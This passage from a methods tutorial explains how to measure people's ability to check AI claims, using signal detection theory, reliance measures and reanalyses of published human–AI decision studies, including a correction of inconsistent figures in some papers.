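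Qu and colleagues suggest that confidence values helped people interpret the highlighted sentences by showing which genres needed only a quick check and which deserved suspicion. The time people spent on each genre gives this some support. With highlighting alone, they divided their attention fairly evenly between genres. With confidence values as well, they concentrated more on some genres than on others, and this difference was significant. This shows that the confidence values changed what people looked at, but not that they improved people's judgement.

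The paper also states that people agreed less often when they had both aids than in the baseline. The average yes-rate was lower, 71.0% compared with 73.3%, but the paper's chart of significant differences does not appear to mark this pair, so the drop could be chance. The chart does mark the yes-rate as lower with highlighting than in the baseline or with confidence values alone, and lower with both aids than with confidence values alone.

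The conclusion that people rejected more wrong claims doesn't depend on the drop in yes-rate. If the yes-rate had stayed at 73.3% while accuracy rose by 4.5 points, F would still have fallen by 4.5 points. A significance test of F would have been the most direct evidence, but F wasn't one of the five measures the researchers tested.

### Larger gains on difficult genres

Qu and colleagues also conclude that the aids helped more in challenging situations. With both aids, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than at baseline on films whose predicted genres included Mystery, 9.4 points higher for Fantasy, 10.0 for War Film and 13.8 for Period Piece. On films without the given genre, it was only three to four points higher. The pattern was significant only for Period Piece.

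A high share of wrong claims may partly explain both the low scores on these four genres and their larger gains. Across all films, the aids raised the catch rate by 6.8 points but recall by only about two. Accuracy on a genre with only wrong claims would therefore rise by 6.8 points even if the aids worked no better there than elsewhere. Difficulty or chance would have to explain the remaining gains on these genres, which are about three to seven points.

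### Checking whether published figures agree

The same formulas can expose mistakes in a paper. Qu and colleagues (2023) had 30 people check topic labels on medical articles in a laboratory study. They report a baseline accuracy of 60.0%, a recall of 68.3% and a yes-rate of 58.3%, but later write that people in the baseline condition agreed 58.6% of the time.

On a balanced set, Y = H − A + 0.5, so the yes-rate is 68.3 − 60.0 + 50 = 58.3%. The later figure must be wrong. It equals the yes-rate with the aids, so someone probably copied it from the wrong condition.

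Because the study was small, the percentages even reveal the original counts. Each interface had 180 decisions about correct labels and 180 about wrong ones:

| | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without aids | 123 of 180 | 87 of 180 | 210 of 360 (58.3%) | 216 of 360 (60.0%) |
| With aids | 129 of 180 | 82 of 180 | 211 of 360 (58.6%) | 227 of 360 (63.1%) |

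The disputed yes-rates differ by one acceptance. With 211 acceptances in the baseline condition, and the same 123 correct ones, accuracy would have been 59.7% instead of the published 60.0%. The mistake doesn't affect the study's conclusions.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) extends this kind of check to 20 measures that come from a single table of counts. If no table could produce all the reported scores, either a score is wrong or the experiment wasn't as described. The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) runs such tests by searching for counts that fit the reported scores, their rounding and the description of the experiment.

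When a paper has averaged its scores over several test sets, *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores* supports only four measures: accuracy, recall, the catch rate and balanced accuracy. It doesn't support precision, whose denominator varies.

Baygin and colleagues show the danger of testing averaged scores as if they came from one pooled set. The scores in their example seemed inconsistent only when tested this way. Their guide also distinguishes inconsistent reports from those with too little information to tell whether they are consistent.

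The same check would give a false alarm for the film study. Its baseline precision of 55.9% and yes-rate of 73.3% imply a recall of 82.0%, but the published recall is 81.0%. The figures differ because the researchers averaged precision by sequence. Accuracy and yes-rate are therefore the right figures for calculating H and F in that study.

### Explanations for answers people can't check

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge answers that they can't check themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but would struggle with problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four correct and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was right. Four problems were the same for everyone and the other four were drawn at random. Participants earned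 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of their base pay.

The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **No explanation:** only the problem and the answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the text that the model produced while working towards its answer.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, written by another model.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer was correct, written afterwards by a model that had instructions to defend it.
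- **Two-sided explanation:** reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong, also written afterwards.

These are the results in percent. The last two columns follow from accuracy and recall, since on a balanced set H − F = 2A − 1:

| Condition | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 53.8 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 53.3 | 7.6 |
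| One-sided explanation | 58.3 | 56.2 | 75.0 | 58.4 | 16.6 |
| Summary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 55.2 | 20.8 |
| Two-sided explanation | 60.4 | 59.1 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

People discriminated equally well with the two-sided explanation and with the reasoning trace. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, and on a balanced set equal accuracy means equal H − F. Both conditions beat no explanation by 13 points. These figures contradict Palod and colleagues' conclusion that the two-sided explanation is "the only condition that genuinely improves users' ability to distinguish" correct answers from incorrect ones.

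People given two-sided explanations said yes less often than people given the trace. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, they would accept about eight fewer of each. This is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. If the two mistakes are equally bad and half the answers are wrong, it makes no difference.

The researchers also report an F0.5 score of 0.606 for the two-sided explanation and 0.589 for the trace. But the trace's precision and recall give

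$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times 0.579 \times 0.760}{0.25 \times 0.579 + 0.760} = 0.608$$

The published scores for the other four conditions are correct. With this score corrected, the trace and the two-sided explanation are nearly tied on F0.5 as well.

### Two sets of figures in one paper

If 25 people each judged eight answers, they would make 200 decisions, so accuracy would have to be a multiple of 0.5%. The trace's accuracy of 60.4% isn't a multiple of 0.5%, but it fits 116 correct decisions out of the 192 that 24 people would make. The same reasoning shows that the figures above come from 24 people in every condition except the one without explanations, where they come from 23.

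Figures elsewhere in the paper are consistent with a sample that has one more person in every condition except the two-sided one. One table mixes the two samples, listing a summary accuracy of 56.2% beside acceptance rates that imply 57.5%.

The larger sample is better for comparing each explanation with no explanation, because the paper gives yes-rates for it. The changes, in percentage points, are:

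| Compared with no explanation | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | +4.9 | +8.7 | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Summary | +4.4 | +1.2 | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| Reasoning trace | +7.4 | +7.2 | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Two-sided explanation | +7.3 | 0.0 | +7.3 | −7.3 |

With two-sided explanations, accuracy rose while the yes-rate stayed at 57.3%, so the increase in correct answers accepted equalled the decrease in wrong answers accepted. With the trace, nearly all of the improvement came from people accepting more correct answers. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers, since it raised the yes-rate more than accuracy.

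Palod and colleagues also write that two-sided explanations are the only kind with which people both accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than with no explanation. But the same was true of the summary in both samples, and of the trace in the larger sample, although the trace's margin of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful.

They also claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But false trust as they define it, 1 − P, fell from 47.3% to 41.9% with traces and to 43.9% with one-sided explanations. The claim is closer to the truth if false trust means F, but then it applies only to one-sided explanations.

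The results of the statistical models in the paper's appendix fit the arithmetic better than they fit the paper's summary. The models compare every condition with the two-sided explanation, allowing for differences between people and between problems. The odds of a right judgement were almost the same with the trace as with the two-sided explanation (a ratio of 1.01, p = 0.93). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.4 times as high with the trace, which was not significant (p = 0.14), but groups of 25 are too small to rule out a real difference. With the one-sided explanation, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high, which was significant (p = 0.017). The study's best-supported finding is therefore that giving both sides leads people to accept fewer wrong answers than arguing only for the answer does.

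Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, the case the researchers most wanted to study, accuracy was 46.7% without an explanation, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 58.9% with the trace. When they thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was slightly higher with the two-sided explanation (64.0%) than with the trace (61.7%). The paper reports accuracy and false trust for these groups but not the yes-rate or the base rate, so H and F can't be calculated.

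### When an explanation seems helpful

After each judgement, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, the two-sided one 72%, the summary 64% and the trace 56%.

Palod and colleagues report that people who found a trace helpful were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for people who didn't, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from this difference. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, and people who found a trace unhelpful tended to say no. H and F avoid this problem because they are calculated separately for correct and wrong answers.

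The base rate in each group is unknown, but the paper gives accuracy, yes-rate and false trust, which is enough to find it. For the helpful traces, precision is 56.1%, so

$$\pi = 1 - 0.558 + 0.867 \times (2 \times 0.561 - 1) = 0.55$$

The same calculation for every group gives these acceptance rates:

| Explanation | Helpful: correct accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Unhelpful: correct accepted | Unhelpful: wrong accepted |
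|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| One-sided | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-sided | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted almost everything, and they accepted correct answers only four points more often than wrong ones. Among people who found it unhelpful, the gap was 30 points. The pattern reversed for the two-sided explanation, where people who found it helpful were good at telling correct answers from wrong ones and people who didn't were close to guessing.

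This supports two-sided explanations more strongly than the overall results do, since it suggests that people can recognise when such an explanation is useful to them. But the evidence is thin. Participants rated the explanation after making their decision, so someone who had already rejected an answer may have rated its explanation unhelpful for that reason. Some groups are also tiny. For example, the rates for unhelpful one-sided explanations come from 16 correct and 18 wrong answers.

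A newer experiment also found that people don't necessarily like the explanations that help them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The final answers were all originally correct, and the researchers inserted a single error into some of the reasoning. Participants had to find a faulty step rather than accept or reject an answer.

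Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain steps. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms, reporting errors in reasoning that had none. Greater caution can't explain both results, because a more cautious person would raise more false alarms but also find more errors. If a format leads people to miss more errors and raise more false alarms, they are worse at telling correct reasoning from incorrect, and the format is worse however the two mistakes are weighted.

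## Separating discrimination from the tendency to agree

The lenient, moderate and strict people in the precision example judged the same 200 claims. Their recall (H) and false acceptance rates (F) were very different, but they were equally good at telling correct claims from wrong ones according to signal detection theory, which models how people decide to say yes.

### An impression and a threshold

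When the owner of the photo app looks at a picture, she gets a stronger or weaker impression that it shows Anna. The theory places these impressions on a single scale. Correct claims tend to give stronger impressions than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap, because in some pictures the sister looks more like Anna than Anna does in others. The owner says yes whenever her impression is above a threshold.

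*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the simplest version of the model and applies it to people who work with alarms and other decision aids. In this version, impressions from the two kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). If *d′* is zero, the curves coincide and the person can't tell the two kinds of case apart.

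Nobody can observe the impressions, but H and F are enough to calculate d′. This requires the function *z*, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve. z(*p*) is the point that has a share *p* of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. (Spreadsheets calculate it with the function NORM.S.INV.)

Put the centre of the wrong claims at 0, the centre of the correct claims at d′ and the threshold at *t*. The person accepts the part of each curve that lies above *t*, which means that

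$$z(H) = d' - t, \qquad z(F) = -t$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the threshold and leaves d′. The threshold itself is easiest to interpret as a distance from the midpoint between the two curves, which is called *c*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = t - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

A negative c means the person leans towards yes, and a positive c means she leans towards no. When c is zero, she rejects correct claims as often as she accepts wrong ones.

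| Person | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 84% | 50% | 34 points | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Moderate | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Strict | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 0.99 | +0.50 |

All three people discriminate equally well by d′, but the moderate person scores four points higher on Youden's J (H − F). This is because, under this model, J is highest when c is zero and falls as the threshold moves away from zero in either direction.

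### ROC curves and confidence ratings

If the owner gradually lowered her threshold, H and F would both rise from 0% to 100%. Plotting H against F at every threshold gives her ROC curve, the same kind of curve used in the dispute over police lineups. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where she rejects everything, and ends in the top right, where she always agrees. If d′ is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal because H always equals F. The larger d′ is, the closer the curve bends to the top left corner, where a perfect judge would be. The lenient, moderate and strict people are at different points on the same curve.

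A yes-or-no experiment gives only one point per person, but confidence ratings give several. Suppose someone rates each of the 200 claims instead of accepting or rejecting it:

| Rating | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Correct claims rated this high or higher | Wrong claims rated this high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely right | 50 | 16 | 50% | 16% |
| Probably right | 19 | 15 | 69% | 31% |
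| Probably wrong | 15 | 19 | 84% | 50% |
| Surely wrong | 16 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

Counting only "surely right" as a yes gives the strict person's H and F. Also counting "probably right" gives the moderate person's, and also counting "probably wrong" gives the lenient person's. One set of ratings therefore traces the curve without anyone changing their threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), the measure used in the lie-detection study, is 0.76 when d′ is 0.99. Palod and colleagues, who tested explanations of answers to exam problems, asked participants how confident they were after each judgement, so their data could produce such a curve.

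### What d′ and c add to H and F

These estimates come from the published or recalculated rates in the 2021 film-genre study and in the study by Palod and colleagues:

| Study and condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, baseline | 81.0% | 65.6% | 0.48 | −0.64 |
| Films, confidence values | 82.0% | 66.6% | 0.49 | −0.67 |
| Films, highlighted sentences | 80.0% | 59.3% | 0.61 | −0.54 |
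| Films, both | 83.1% | 58.8% | 0.74 | −0.59 |
| Exam problems, answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Exam problems, reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Exam problems, two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the film study, d′ rose by about half when people got both aids, while c hardly changed. The aids seem to have helped people discriminate without making them much warier. In the exam study, d′ differed by only 0.04 between the reasoning trace and the two-sided explanation. That difference is too small to interpret, because each estimate has a margin of error of almost 0.4 either way, even assuming all 192 decisions behind it were independent.

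d′ and c contain the same information as H and F, so they can't reveal anything that the two rates don't already hold. What the model adds is a prediction of what would happen at another threshold. If the film participants with both aids had kept the same d′ but had no bias towards yes, H and the catch rate would both have been about 64%. They would have caught 64% of the errors instead of 41%, but accuracy would have risen only from 62.2% to 64.4%. Their readiness to agree explains why so many errors got through, but their low accuracy comes mainly from weak discrimination.

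Values of d′ calculated from group averages are only approximate, because z is not linear. The lenient and strict people average 67% for H and 33% for F, which gives a d′ of 0.88, although each has a d′ of 0.99. The film study's true average d′ is probably somewhat higher than the value in the table, since some workers must have been stricter than others.

### When leaning towards yes is the best policy

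A bias isn't necessarily a fault. Douer and Meyer give the standard formula for the threshold that produces the best results on average. Applied to the checking of claims, it tells a person to say yes when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a correct claim as from a wrong one, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong claim}}{\text{cost of rejecting a correct claim}}$$

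The corresponding c is ln β / d′. On a balanced set with equal costs, β is 1 and the best c is zero.

The owner of the photo app has an H of 83.3% and an F of 62.5%, so her d′ is 0.65 and her c is −0.64. The app is right 60% of the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 0.67 and the best c is −0.62, very close to hers. Although she misses five of the app's eight errors, no other threshold would raise her expected accuracy above 65%, so she could only improve it by getting better at telling the sisters apart.

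The best c also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If including a picture of the sister in the album were three times as bad as missing a picture of Anna, the best c would be about +1.07. The owner would accept only 8% of the sister's pictures, but also only 23% of Anna's. Someone who discriminates poorly can avoid one kind of mistake only by making the other very often.

### Where d′ can mislead

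The model assumes that impressions of correct and wrong claims are equally spread out, which may not be true if, for example, some wrong claims are absurd and others nearly true. Suppose the impressions of wrong claims have a standard deviation of 1.5 and those of correct claims have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean one unit higher. A person with a low threshold might accept 93% of the correct claims and 63% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.17. With a threshold two units higher, the same person would accept 31% and 16%, and d′ would drop to 0.50. A researcher would conclude that she had become worse at judging, when she had only become more cautious.

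Confidence ratings can reveal this problem. Under the model, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the wrong claims divided by the spread of the correct ones. The slope is 1 when the spreads are equal and 1.5 in this example. It can't be estimated from a single pair of H and F.

Rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem, because z is infinite for both. They occur often in short tests. If every worker in the film study's baseline condition had accepted 81% of correct claims and 65.6% of wrong ones, about 43% of the ten-film sequences would have had at least one rate of 0% or 100%.

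Zhou (2026) dealt with such rates in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* by adding 0.5 to every count of hits and false alarms. The usual form of this correction also adds 1 to the number of cases of each kind. Someone who judges five correct and five wrong claims perfectly then has a hit rate of 5.5/6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/6, which gives a d′ of 2.77. Perfect judgement of 50 claims of each kind gives a d′ of 4.67. Corrected values are therefore comparable only between tests of the same length.

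Estimating one person's d′ takes a lot of data, even when their rates aren't extreme. After 200 claims, the moderate person's d′ of 0.99 would have a margin of error of about 0.36. After ten claims the margin would be around 1.6, too wide to tell a good judge from a guesser. Probit regression, a statistical model fitted to everyone's individual decisions, can instead estimate d′ and c for a whole group.

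Zhou's experiment also shows that d′ depends on what counts as the signal. Eighteen graduate students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage, with help from a simulated detection system. Finding a forbidden item counted as a hit whatever the system had advised, so d′ describes how well the student and the system did together. A student who always followed the most reliable system, which was right 90% of the time, would have had the system's own d′ of 2.56. But in a verification task, a user who always agrees has a corrected d′ of zero on a balanced set.

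Students using that system averaged only 1.87 when it added "warning" and "possible safe" messages for uncertain cases. They did significantly better when it gave only "danger" or "safe", but each level of reliability had just six students. Zhou also excluded a participant who was less accurate than the system, which makes people look better compared with the system alone.

### Asking people for their own answer first

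None of these measures shows what a person believed before she saw the AI's claim. If the owner accepts a picture of the sister, she may have mistaken it for Anna herself, or the label may have changed her mind. To find out, an experimenter can ask who is in each picture before showing the label. For the 20 pictures that the app labelled "Anna", the result might be:

| Who is in the picture | Owner's first answer | Pictures | Accepted after seeing the label |
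|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | 8 | 8 |
| Anna | Sister | 4 | 2 |
| Sister | Anna | 3 | 3 |
| Sister | Sister | 5 | 2 |

She accepts ten pictures of Anna and five of the sister, as before. But we can now see that only two of her five wrong acceptances were due to the label, and that she would have made the other three without the app.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates:

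- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which her final answer is right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which her final answer is right.

The owner's RAIR is 2/4, or 50%, and her RSR is 3/5, or 60%. Both measures leave out the eleven pictures on which she and the app agreed from the start, because she could neither switch to the app's answer nor hold out against it. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, AI answer and final answer. It marks the four in which the first answer and the AI answer are both right or both wrong as not applicable to these measures. The owner's excluded pictures include three of the app's eight errors, so RSR can't replace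 the catch rate.

The review covers 22 studies, 20 of which asked people to answer first. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR and thirteen reported "over-reliance". The review calculates over-reliance as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones after the AI's advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. By this formula, the owner's over-reliance is 2/9, or 22%. Dividing by only the disagreements in which the app was wrong gives 40% (1 − RSR), and her F is 62.5%. A paper that reports "over-reliance" without a formula could mean any of these three measures.

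RAIR and RSR are most useful together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only described features (99% confidence interval). RSR was 0.8 to 19.8% lower with examples than without them (95% confidence interval). The intervals are wide, but examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer whether or not it was right, which would have looked like an improvement if the study had reported only RAIR.

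*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that, overall, people used an AI's advice appropriately 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points more often when it came with explanations in plain language. In one comparison, however, they correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. Explanations made people follow advice more, and this effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence of better discrimination.

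### A model of when to take advice

Berger and colleagues treat these disagreements as a signal detection task. They analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. Let *p* be the person's accuracy alone and π the AI's. Let H<sub>d</sub> and F<sub>d</sub> be the rates at which the person accepts right and wrong advice that contradicts her first answer. With only two possible answers, H<sub>d</sub> is RAIR and F<sub>d</sub> is 1 − RSR. The accuracy of the person with the AI's advice is then

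$$A_{\text{team}} = p\pi + p(1-\pi)(1-F_d) + (1-p)\pi H_d$$

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start. In the second, the person is right and keeps her answer despite the AI's wrong advice. In the third, she is wrong and switches to the AI's right answer. The formula assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, and that the person and the AI make mistakes independently.

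The formula also explains when a bias towards acceptance helps. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are

$$\frac{\pi(1-p)}{p(1-\pi)}$$

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the odds are even and the best c is zero. Otherwise, she should lean towards accepting the AI's answer if the AI is more accurate, and towards keeping her own if she is. She should lean further when her discrimination is weaker.

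In one dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the AI would be right in about 86% of their disagreements, so people could have done much better just by accepting more of its advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so under the same assumption the AI would be right in only 42% of disagreements. People's bias there was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped a lot.

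Across all ten datasets, people accepted contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The film participants' c of −0.64 isn't directly comparable, because Berger and colleagues' figures leave out every case where the person already agreed with the AI, and those cases make up much of an ordinary yes-rate.

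Per 100 cases, the AI contradicted the person 34 times, and it was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34. They would have been right in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer, and in between 21 and 22 with the best threshold for their d′. When discrimination is this weak, even the best threshold is hardly better than always following the more accurate party.

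Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. It was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They attribute the lower accuracy of advice to both weak discrimination and reluctance to switch, but the averages suggest that reluctance was the main cause. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.48, barely higher than that of people who received advice, but a c of −0.31, compared with +0.63 for people who received advice.

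The same averages imply that tiebreakers settled 21 of 34 disagreements correctly, and always accepting the AI's answer would have settled the same number correctly. The comparison is rough because results varied between datasets, but it suggests that giving the AI's answer more weight could provide some of the procedure's benefit without a second person.

The model correctly predicted whether advice or tiebreaking would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers estimated d′ and c from the same data they used to test the predictions. In four of the ten datasets, they also had to infer how often people switched by comparing one group that saw the AI's advice with another that didn't. When the AI explained its advice, they found no consistent rise in d′ or fall in c.

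### Losses from relying too much and from following the wrong advice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu and colleagues, objects to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose the photo app now names one of the two sisters in every picture, and the owner answers first. They disagree about 40 pictures. The app is right on 16 of the 20 blurry ones and eight of the 20 sharp ones. The owner can see which pictures are blurry but has no other clue about who is right. She does best by accepting the app's answer on the blurry pictures and keeping her own on the sharp ones. She then gets 16 + 12 = 28 right but also accepts four wrong labels. Most reliance measures would count those four as over-reliance, although accepting them was the best decision she could have made.

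Guo and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, which would be 50% under this policy. They then compare four scores:

- **Baseline (R<sub>0</sub>):** the better of always following the AI and always following the person's own answer. Here the app wins by 24 to 16.
- **Benchmark (R):** the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information, here 28.
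- **Benchmark at the person's level of reliance (R<sub>m</sub>):** the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the person does.
- **Actual score (B).**

Suppose the owner follows the app on 15 blurry pictures and 15 sharp ones, without being able to tell which labels of each kind are right. On average she gets 13 blurry pictures and nine sharp ones right, so B is 22. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the app 30 times would do so on all 20 blurry pictures and on ten sharp ones, for a score of 26. The two losses are

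$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0} = \frac{28-26}{28-24} = 50\%$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0} = \frac{26-22}{28-24} = 100\%$$

Combining the two answers could gain at most four pictures over using the better one alone, and this maximum is the unit for both losses. The owner loses two pictures by following the app too often and four by following it on the wrong pictures. She ends up two pictures below the baseline, so she would have done better by always following the app.

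Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the logic questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations did not improve performance because they led people to rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warning them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, whereas helping them spot the questions it was likely to get wrong could have helped more.

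In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using people's answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, while the reliance loss was similar.

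The framework doesn't require bell-curve distributions, but its results depend on how well researchers can estimate the ideal score. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated every text as unique, so their ideal decision-maker in effect knew in each case whether the person or the AI was right. No real person could know this, so some of the discrimination loss must come from unavoidable mistakes. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

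In their third example, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some gave their own prediction before they saw the AI's. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Asking for a first answer can therefore change how people use the advice, so RAIR and RSR may not describe people who see the AI's claim straight away.

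## What changes when the AI is rarely wrong

Half the claims in the 2021 film study were wrong, and so were 30% of the details in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. People who check an AI in ordinary use may meet far fewer errors. Suppose someone behaves like the average participant with the film study's baseline interface, accepting 81% of correct claims and 65.6% of wrong ones. If she treats each kind of claim the same way whichever AI she is checking, her scores are:

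| AI is right | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Precision | Catch rate | Accuracy of the always-agree user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 73.3% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 34.4% | 50% |
| 80% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 83.2% | 34.4% | 80% |
| 95% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 95.9% | 34.4% | 95% |
| 99% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 99.2% | 34.4% | 99% |

Her judgement is equally poor in every row, but her accuracy rises by 21 points and her precision by 41 between the first row and the third. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the user who always agrees is 16 points more accurate than she is and nearly matches her precision, despite catching no errors.

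Of 1,000 claims by that AI, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. The person accepts 770 of the correct claims and 33 of the wrong ones. She rejects 180 correct claims and 17 wrong ones, so only about 9% of her rejections are right.

Accuracy, yes-rate and precision change with the mix of claims, but H, F and the measures derived from them alone (the catch rate, Youden's J, balanced accuracy, d′ and c) don't. An experimenter can take H and F from a balanced study and recalculate the other measures for a better AI, but the results depend on the assumption that people will keep behaving the same way.

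### A better AI can reverse a ranking

In the study of extracted details, people with the full article were more accurate than people with a language model's explanation. The estimated H and F for each group give a different order for an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time:

| Supporting information | Catch rate | Accuracy, 30% wrong | Accuracy, 5% wrong | Errors accepted per 1,000 answers, 5% wrong |
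|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 85.7% | 90% | 13 |
| Three passages | 81% | 83.1% | 84% | 10 |
| Language-model explanation | 41% | 80.8% | 95% | 30 |

When the AI is rarely wrong, the explanation moves from last place to first in accuracy, because people using it hardly ever rejected a correct answer. It overtakes the full article once the AI is right more than about 82% of the time, although people using it let through more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. A company that chose its interface by accuracy would therefore choose differently depending on how good its AI was, and with a good AI it would pick the interface that leads people to catch the fewest mistakes.

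In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants judged whether to accept or reject an alignment between two- and three-dimensional images. The researchers tested them on equal numbers of the AI's correct acceptances, correct rejections, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, then weighted the results by how often each occurs in practice. Weighted accuracy was 54.7% for people alone, 71% for people who saw the AI's verdict, and 68% for people who also saw explanations. People who saw only the verdict scored highest even though they often missed the AI's errors. Explanations helped modestly with certain errors, but the AI was usually right, so errors counted for less in the weighted score than in the test.

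### A test from research on lying

The person in the first table accepts 81% of correct claims but rejects only 34.4% of wrong ones, so she becomes more accurate as the AI improves. Each percentage point the AI gains in accuracy adds 0.466 points to hers, which is the difference between the two rates.

The same pattern appears in experiments in which people judge whether someone is lying. Levine, Park and McCornack described it in 1999, and Levine calls it the *veracity effect* in *Deception and Deception Detection*. People tend to believe what others tell them, so they judge truths more accurately than lies. Levine and Park later proposed a model of overall accuracy that is the same as the formula for A, with honest messages in place of correct claims.

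*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. With equal numbers of truths and lies, the formula gives an accuracy of 54%, which matches the reported average. If 95% of the messages had been true, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 60%, even though the judges would have been no better at spotting lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls even splits of truths and lies "ubiquitous" in this field.

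The formula only adds up right decisions, so accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of truths unless people become more trusting or more suspicious as that share changes. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) varied the share in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. They found a linear effect in all three, both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched.

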